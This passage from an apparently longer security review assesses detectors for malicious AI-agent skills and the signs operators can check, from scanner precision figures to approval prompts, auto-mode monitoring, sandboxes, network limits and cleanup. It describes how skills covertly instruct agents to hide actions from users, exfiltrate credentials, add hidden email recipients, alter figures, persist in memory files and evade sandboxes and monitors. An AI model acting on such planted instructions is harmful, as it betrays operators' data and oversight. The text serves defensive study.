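*Do Not Mention This to the User* claims a 90-fold improvement in precision over pattern matching alone. Its procedure, which adds a sandbox run and human review, has 99.6% precision, compared with at most 1.1% for Cisco's scanner. Most of that gap comes from the difference in how common malicious skills were in the two samples. The 99.6% is from a test set of 300 skills, half of them malicious. The 1.1% appears to be for the whole survey, where only 157 of 98,380 skills were confirmed malicious, and it assumes that Cisco's scanner caught all 157.

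At a precision of 1.1%, the scanner would then have flagged about 14,300 skills, including roughly 14% of the harmless ones. On a test set where half the skills were malicious, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 87%. Checking behaviour is probably more precise than matching patterns, but its advantage is much smaller when its 99.6% is compared with 87% rather than 1.1%.

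The 99.6% figure is also doubtful. The paper reports an average of 0.6 false alarms per round over five rounds, or three among the 150 harmless skills. That is a false-alarm rate of 2%, which limits precision to about 98%. Across both registries, a 2% rate would produce nearly 2,000 false alarms.

#### From a test set to seven registries

The detector in *MalSkills* had 95% precision on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills. Its precision fell to 65% on 150,108 skills from seven registries, where its developers confirmed that 400 of the 620 skills it flagged were malicious. They attribute the drop to the rarity of malicious skills on real registries.

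That is surely part of the reason, but rarity alone would predict a much larger drop. The detector flagged 5% of the harmless skills in the test. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms on the registries, but it raised 220. The harmless skills in the test were popular ones, which may be more complex than the average listing and so more likely to look suspicious. The detector's recall on the registries is unknown because nobody has checked the skills it did not flag.

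### False alarms in everyday use

Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, reports that a small firm, Workloft, ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector on the 53 skills it already used. Six were its own and 47 came bundled with its tools. SkillSpector cleared 15, marked 23 for caution and marked the other 15 as not to be installed. Nearly all of the skills in this last group were official plugins from the tools' vendors.

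SkillSpector raised a prompt injection alarm on a passage that protected the agent from prompt injection, because the passage quoted an example of hostile text that matched the scanner's rule. Another alarm, for data theft, concerned evaluation scripts that read settings and started other programs, as such scripts normally do.

This is a single small case. Workloft used SkillSpector's pattern matching without its language model, and several of the flagged plugins explain how to write skills or hooks, so they discuss what the rules look for. Churchill also treats official plugins as harmless, which is a reasonable assumption but not an independent check of each one. Still, advising against 15 of 53 skills (28%) is within the range that *SKILLLITE* found, where SkillSpector in pattern-matching mode flagged between 14% and 28% of the harmless skills in the three test sets.

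Churchill recommends scanning every new skill, reading each finding and never letting the scanner block installations automatically. This is practical for a firm with 53 skills but much harder for a registry with tens of thousands, which has to automate most of its decisions.

#### Scanners that disagree

ClawHub displays results from several scanners, and they often conflict. *After the Party* (2026) found that its three scanners disagreed on 38% of the listings they had all covered (23,702 of 61,990). In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), OpenClaw's security team compared VirusTotal, a pattern-matching program and SkillSpector. No two of them agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged.

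Some of this disagreement is expected because the scanners check for different things. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub had judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. The team attributes this gap to antivirus engines finding malware in bundled code, while SkillSpector's language model checks more for undisclosed behaviour and excessive authority. These percentages aren't quite recall, because ClawHub's verdict isn't an independent measure of whether a skill is malicious.

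Agreement between scanners doesn't prove that a skill is safe either. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) points out that scanners with similar methods can miss the same threats, and one TrojanPony listing had passed three security audits. A skill with no malicious intent can also break an operator's rules. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) found 705 skills that every ClawHub check had rated clean but that included instructions for the agent to do something many organisations forbid. In a manual review of 100 of them, the detection was correct for 92, and none of those showed any sign of malicious intent.

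### Why a good test result may not carry over

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that, on Snyk's own test set, its critical detectors caught 90–100% of the skills the team had confirmed as malicious and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. High recall was almost guaranteed, however, because the confirmed skills could not include any that every detector had missed.

The absence of false alarms is better evidence, though it is based on only 100 skills. The team says that the result holds only for its curated test set and that running the detectors doesn't guarantee security. In *MalSkillBench*, Snyk's Agent Scan caught 28.7% of the malicious skills. This may have been a different configuration, since the benchmark lists the tool as rule-based, while Snyk's own survey also used language models.

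The recall of Cisco's scanner without a language model varied widely between tests. It was 7% on the January survey's skills, 26% and 36% in two runs on MalSkillBench, and 71% on SkillTrustBench. Truong-Le and colleagues measured 91%, but in their test the scanner also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless skills. Different versions and alarm thresholds probably explain some of this range. The rest comes from the samples, because a fixed set of rules does well when the attacks resemble those it was written to catch.

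For *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged malicious skills from 11 public collections, including MalSkillBench, and removed duplicates, which left 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. They then trained simple programs to tell the two classes apart by their wording. When they split the skills at random into training and test sets, the best program had an average F1 of 0.93 out of 1 across the two classes. When the test skills came from collections not used in training, its score fell to 0.67. It still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones.

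Keeping similar malicious skills from appearing in both sets lowered the score only to 0.92, so near-copies were not the main cause. The program had probably learned each collection's typical writing style and then wrongly flagged skills written in an unfamiliar style. The labels are also not perfectly reliable, since 34 skills were labeled malicious in one collection and harmless in another.

Attackers can also respond to a scanner once it is in use, and researchers have shown that static scanners can be evaded.

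Even a method that relies on observed behaviour can give different results later. The *MalSkills* team tried to retrieve the 157 malicious skills from the January survey but could get only 57, because many of the repositories were gone. The survey's published detection program detected six of those 57 when the team ran it. On the team's own 200-skill test set, the same program caught nine of the 100 malicious skills and flagged ten of the harmless ones. *MalSkills* notes that the program was built for a large survey, not as a finished scanner. The survey also relied on two people to make the final decision. Some of the attackers' servers may have shut down since the survey, which would have left a sandbox with much less to record.

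## What an operator can observe before, during and after use

Scanner verdicts are often wrong, and even a correct one can go out of date, so an operator also needs signs they can check themselves. Most signs reveal only one or two of the three harms (data theft, unintended tool chains and altered actions). Some don't appear if the operator has approved a tool in advance.

### Before installation

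Looking up a skill's publisher takes a minute and is sometimes enough to decide whether to trust the skill. By 2 February, VirusTotal had analysed 314 skills from hightower6eu, the most active ClawHavoc account, and judged all of them malicious. An operator checking the account's uploads could have seen hundreds of skills on unrelated subjects, nearly all a few days old.

A respectable history is weaker evidence of safety. The TrojanPony attacker added malware to 20 repositories belonging to a real developer, and postmark-mcp worked normally for fifteen versions before it began copying email.

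Stars and download counts are even weaker evidence. The stars shown for AIR's test skill came from a collection that other people had built, and the download counts for the Paperclip clones included many repeats. Even an accurate count shows only that many people installed a skill. Thousands of satisfied users may not have noticed that a skill silently copies their email.

Operators also have to find all their skills. Datadog Security Labs points out that Claude Code automatically loads skills from an extra folder the user adds for context, and that a skill deep inside a project may load later. Someone who checks only their personal skills folder misses both. If one of these skills contains a command that Claude Code runs while loading the text, it can run before the model can reject it.

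#### Reading the files

A skill's instructions can matter more than its code. VirusTotal describes a skill called Yahoo Finance that contained almost no code and that no antivirus engine flagged. But its instructions required the user to download and run an outside program on both Windows and Mac.

The files that a skill's scripts open are a useful clue. The credential-theft skills found by Etteib and colleagues search for private keys, settings files and cloud account files. A skill that formats slides has no obvious need for any of these.

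An instruction to hide something from the user is a strong warning sign, because legitimate skills rarely need one. Its absence means little, since most of the malicious skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User* contain no such instruction. Among those malicious skills, the paper found almost no correlation between the length of SKILL.md and the number of problems. It didn't compare them with legitimate skills, so length might still help tell the two apart. A harmless-sounding name doesn't show that a skill is safe. One called math-calculator gave an outsider a live command line on the operator's machine.

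Links need separate attention because the page behind a link can change after the review. This happened in AIR's test, which *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces through the records the test left on GitHub. An operator who needs a skill that fetches outside instructions could save a reviewed copy of the page and point the link to that copy.

### Comparing the description with the behaviour

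The most systematic check is to compare everything a skill does with its description. Anything the description doesn't mention is a shadow feature. *Do Not Mention This to the User* found at least one shadow feature in 115 of its 157 malicious skills (73.2%).

| Type of shadow feature | Share of all shadow features |
|---|---|
| Undocumented network addresses | 47.2% |
| Behaviour that starts only under certain conditions | 18.4% |
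| Deliberately unreadable code | 11.0% |
| Instructions in comments or markup | 6.7% |
| Other, such as silent file changes and hidden logging | 16.7% |

Two of the paper's authors independently compared each skill's documentation with what it did when it ran. They labelled a capability as a shadow feature only if both judged that nobody could infer it from the documentation. They agreed on 91.4% of the classifications (Cohen's kappa 0.83).

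The paper calls this comparison the most productive way to detect malicious skills, on the grounds that honest developers have no reason to hide functions. But it doesn't report how often honest skills have undocumented functions. Some honest skills, like the Apple Health skill described earlier, also contact companies that their descriptions don't mention, so an undocumented address is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove theft.

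The 73.2% figure also depends heavily on one publisher, the brand imitator. Other publishers contributed only 72 of the malicious skills, so at least 43 of the 115 skills with shadow features must be the brand imitator's near-copies. The paper also used shadow features to define its basic and advanced attack levels, so the rates it reports, 0% of basic attacks and 100% of advanced ones, follow from the definition.

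The remaining 42 malicious skills had no shadow features. A skill can describe its harmful behaviour openly, or describe itself so broadly that almost anything fits. Comparing a skill's description with its behaviour would also miss an altered figure in a report, unless the reviewer checked the output against the source data.

Before installation, an operator has a skill's files but hasn't seen it run, whereas the paper's findings drew on both. The operator can list every address, file location and outside program named in the files, then run the skill in a container with invented data to look for any that the files don't name. These checks are reasonable for a skill that will handle customer records, but a lot of work for one that renames photos.

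Declared permissions would make the comparison easier. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests that skills could declare what they need to access, as phone apps do, and that the agent program could enforce those limits at each tool call. A weather skill, for example, should not need access to private email. *SkillGuard* (2026) implements a similar idea with a file that lists the capabilities a skill may require. A general permission to use the network would still not specify where the data goes.

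#### Fixed versions

Pinning a skill to a fixed version keeps the reviewed files from changing. Developers who upload skills to OpenAI's hosted environment can request a numbered version or the latest one. If they specify neither, they get the version set as the default. VirusTotal recommends pinning versions and reviewing the differences before each update.

This is sensible advice, but there is little direct evidence of how many attacks it prevents. It also works only if the agent program enforces the fixed version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes how four major coding agents failed to do this properly until researchers disclosed the Plugin4Shell flaw in September.

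### Approval prompts

An approval prompt can reveal any of the three harms, but only if it shows the full action. For an email, it must show the text, the attachments and every recipient, including blind copies. For an upload, it must show the file and its destination. If the prompt shows only that a backup script will run, the operator can't tell which files the script might upload or where. Even with a complete prompt, an operator who doesn't know the correct sales figure won't be able to spot a wrong one.

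People also approve dangerous actions that they can see in full. *Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

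In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the experiment is better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, and the experiment didn't involve skills. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

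Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may pay more attention to decisions that come up less often and cover more. That is a reason to save permission prompts for payments, outgoing email and other actions that are hard to undo.

#### What prompts cost

*Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on malicious skills that had already worked against an agent, and also scored how well the agent completed the user's own task. The table gives the results for the model GLM-5 in Claude Code, averaged over ten runs. The first figure in each cell covers the kinds of attack used to develop SkillSonar, the paper's own defence, and the second covers other kinds.

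| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Task score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% / 60.6% | 0.81 / 0.84 |
| Safety paragraph in the system prompt | 41.4% / 48.9% | 0.78 / 0.81 |
| Confirmation before edits and tool calls | 12.2% / 7.3% | 0.65 / 0.72 |
| Same, with common commands approved in advance | 46.0% / 61.0% | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| SkillSonar | 10.4% / 11.5% | 0.78 / 0.72 |

Requiring confirmation blocked most of the attacks but also reduced the agent's useful work. With GPT-5.4, the task score for the second group of attacks fell from 0.77 to 0.26. Approving common commands in advance restored the useful work, but it also let through nearly all the attacks that had worked without confirmation. The test used a standard reply instead of an operator at each pause, so it shows the effect of interrupting an agent, not how well people judge requests.

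Users also commonly approve commands in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a confirmation prompt. Many of these rules cover every Python command. The October 2025 demonstration used the same kind of permission to upload a presentation.

SkillSonar is a skill that tells the agent to check each sensitive action against the user's task. When the agent could decide whether to use it, attacks still succeeded in 40% and 58.2% of cases. The low rates in the table were achieved only when the agent had a standing instruction to consult it. After Yang and colleagues let an attacker adapt to SkillSonar over three rounds, 22.9% of attacks succeeded.

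#### Automatic approval

Anthropic's auto mode has a model review each tool call and block actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) that Anthropic had shown to testers. In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks that included data exfiltration. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's check, it still missed 7% of the attacks. Anthropic reports no test with malicious skills, so it is unclear how often auto mode would detect a hidden recipient in an email the user requested.

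Auto mode is probably better than a tired person approving everything. But it removes most of the prompts where an operator might have noticed something odd, so logs become more important.

### Logs, connections and changed files

A tool-call log records the actions an agent requested from its tools and is the best place to find an unintended chain of tool calls. If the operator asked for a summary, a mailbox search and a package installation should stand out. *SkillScope* (2026) proposes checking whether the user's current task permits each action and whether the task needs it. In one of its examples, a skill produces a report but also sends it to an outsider over Telegram, along with network settings and the computer's command history.

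A log also shows an altered recipient if the model entered the address itself. It is much less useful for scripts. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) explains that when a script uploads a file, the log may contain only the command that started the script. Hooks can also act without the model's involvement. An operator still has to read the log, which may contain hundreds of calls from one afternoon.

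A record of the computer's outgoing connections fills part of that gap because it includes connections made by scripts and hooks. It is mainly useful for detecting data theft. The key-stealing weather skill, for example, got its forecast from one service and sent the operator's keys to another. Encryption usually hides what the skill sent, so the unfamiliar destination may be the only clue. A blind copy sent through the operator's usual mail service would look normal, and a skill can falsify a total without making any connection.

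After trying a skill, an operator can look for new hooks, scheduled tasks, remote-login keys and tool-server settings, and for changes to the agent's instruction files. These file changes can reveal a skill that is setting up future tool chains or altered actions, but not one that only reads a password file and sends it out.

VirusTotal advises making instruction files read-only by default and reviewing every change to them. *Skills.sh's soul-guardian*, one of the tools that automate this, detects changes to SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and similar files, alerts the user and can restore an approved copy. It may undo a change the operator wanted, and because it is a third-party skill, it needs the same review as any other. Its listing gives no figures on how well it works.

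### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox limits the damage even when nobody notices an attack, but it needs to restrict both file and network access. As Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains, an agent with open network access could send out login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and gain network access.

A sandbox can restrict less than an operator expects. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands (those the agent runs as if typing into a terminal), but hooks, tool servers and the program's own file tools still run directly on the computer. A malicious hook would therefore run outside the sandbox. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine restricts these parts too, but any permitted network connection can still leak whatever the agent can read.

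In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures convenience rather than attacks prevented, but people who see fewer prompts may read them more carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

The evidence on network limits is better. Gao and colleagues gave agents malicious skills from public research collections and ordinary tasks that ended with sending a file. Without a defence, harmful data went out in 27.5% of attack runs. With a list of approved destinations, the rate fell to 15.8%, but 75% of attempted transfers still got through.

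The 75% figure covers all attempted attacks, including some that sent data to the same recipient as the user's own task. The list allowed that recipient, so every one of those attempts got through. A fixed list should do much better against a skill that contacts an unfamiliar server, and undocumented addresses are the most common shadow feature. However, the list also blocked legitimate work in 5.7% of the runs with harmless skills.

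Gao and colleagues' own system sets narrower limits for each task. Before the agent starts, the system fixes who may receive data, what kind of file the agent may send and how much data it may send. If the task is to send one report to a client, a second file to the same client exceeds the limit. None of the attempted attacks succeeded, and the system blocked no harmless runs.

The test covered almost only outgoing transfers. A report in the right format with one changed figure might well pass, so the result is weak evidence about altered content. *SkillGuard* did worse in the same study, letting harmful data out in 22.2% of attack runs on Claude Code, compared with 33.3% without a defence. It judged commands by the type of permission they needed and did not check the destination. This comparison comes from the makers of a competing system.

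#### VirusTotal's plug-ins for agents

In April, VirusTotal (2026) presented two experimental, unofficial community plug-ins that let agents check files as they work. One monitors the folders that an OpenClaw agent uses and can quarantine known malware or block suspicious programs. The other, for the Hermes agent, adds VirusTotal's verdicts to the model's context.

The VirusTotal plug-ins are better suited to detecting malware than harmful instructions. By default, the OpenClaw version checks SKILL.md and similar files only by their hash, a fingerprint that identifies exact copies. This keeps private instructions off VirusTotal's servers, but a new malicious skill would have no match. The Hermes version lets the agent continue if VirusTotal is unavailable, and blocks files only if the operator turns on blocking.

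VirusTotal gives no figures on attacks prevented, and its verdicts missed most of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*. *ClawHub's VT Sentinel*, the OpenClaw plug-in, also poses a privacy risk. According to its page, it may upload file contents, depending on its settings and the user's consent.

### After use

An outside service's records can be more informative than the agent's own account of what it did. For email, the operator can open a sent message and check the full recipient list and attachments, which reveals any hidden recipient who received customer data. If a tool server adds the recipient after the agent's call, as postmark-mcp did, the mail provider's delivery record is probably more useful than the agent's log.

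Stolen credentials can show up in account activity as logins from unfamiliar places, new access keys or unexplained charges. VirusTotal notes that stolen model-provider keys give a thief immediate access to the victim's paid credits, so an unusual bill may be the first clue. These signs don't appear if the thief only reads a stolen file, such as a spreadsheet.

An operator can also plant a decoy credential, such as an access key that no legitimate program should use, and set an alert for any attempt to use it. On an ordinary computer, unlike in the researchers' test containers, the alert may come only when the thief tries the key, possibly weeks later. A decoy also can't reveal a skill that takes only documents or changes an email.

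ThreatDown warns that malicious lines in instruction and memory files can remain after the operator deletes the skill, so these files still need checking. An operator who has an earlier copy can compare the two versions. Without one, the operator may mistake a malicious line for a preference that someone asked the agent to remember.

### Removing a malicious skill

Deleting the skill's folder is only part of the repair. *Zealynx's Long-Lived Agent Security*, a security firm's checklist, recommends that operators be able to pause scheduled tasks, cut off any subagents, isolate the agent's stored data and replace credentials quickly. It also recommends keeping enough of the original record to investigate. The original record matters because agent programs condense long conversations and may drop the harmful tool call.

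The next step is to look for everything the skill could have left behind. The samples described earlier added hooks, remote-login keys, recurring jobs and lines in instruction files, and one could leave a connection running in the background. If the skill installed malware, removing these one by one may not be enough, which is why AIR told TrojanPony victims to reinstall Windows.

Credentials need replacing too, because deleting the skill doesn't disable a stolen key. AIR advised doing this from a clean device, since malware still on the old one could capture the new passwords. Starting immediately from another device also gives the thief less time. For ClawHavoc, Antiy advised replacing every password and token connected with OpenClaw, which is safer than replacing only those the skill is known to have read. The operator should also cancel the old keys, since creating new ones doesn't always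 disable them.

VirusTotal recommends short-lived tokens that work only for a particular task. A stolen token might then expire before the thief can use it, and the operator would have fewer permanent keys to replace. But issuing the tokens requires an extra system, which may be too much for someone running an agent at home.

None of the companies giving this advice reports testing how often a cleanup removes everything or how much short-lived tokens reduce losses. A cleanup also can't take back data that a skill has already sent out, so an operator may have to tell the customers or colleagues whose messages were copied.

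### Signs, harms and blind spots

| Sign | Harm it can reveal | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| **Before installation** | | |
| Look-alike publisher or hundreds of new uploads | Any, but only as a reason for suspicion | Hijacked accounts and publishers who wait |
| Undocumented network address | Exfiltration | Addresses added later; some honest skills have them too |
| Demand for secrecy | Any, especially altered actions | Most malicious skills contain none |
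| Instructions behind an outside link | Any | The page can change after review |
| **During use** | | |
| Approval prompt showing the full action | Any | Tools approved in advance, activity inside scripts, inattention |
| Unneeded step in the tool-call log | Unintended tool chains, altered recipients | Activity inside scripts and hooks, false figures |
| Connection to an unfamiliar address | Exfiltration | Data sent through approved services, altered content |
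| New hook, setting or scheduled task | Unintended tool chains, preparation for exfiltration | Skills that act once and change no settings |
| **After use** | | |
| Extra recipient in sent mail | Altered actions, exfiltration by email | Data sent by any other route |
| Unfamiliar login or charge | Exfiltration of credentials | Stolen documents, keys the thief hasn't used yet |
| Use of a decoy credential | Exfiltration of credentials | Skills that take other data or never find the decoy |
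| New lines in memory or instruction files | Altered actions and unintended tool chains in later sessions | Harm that left no change in those files |
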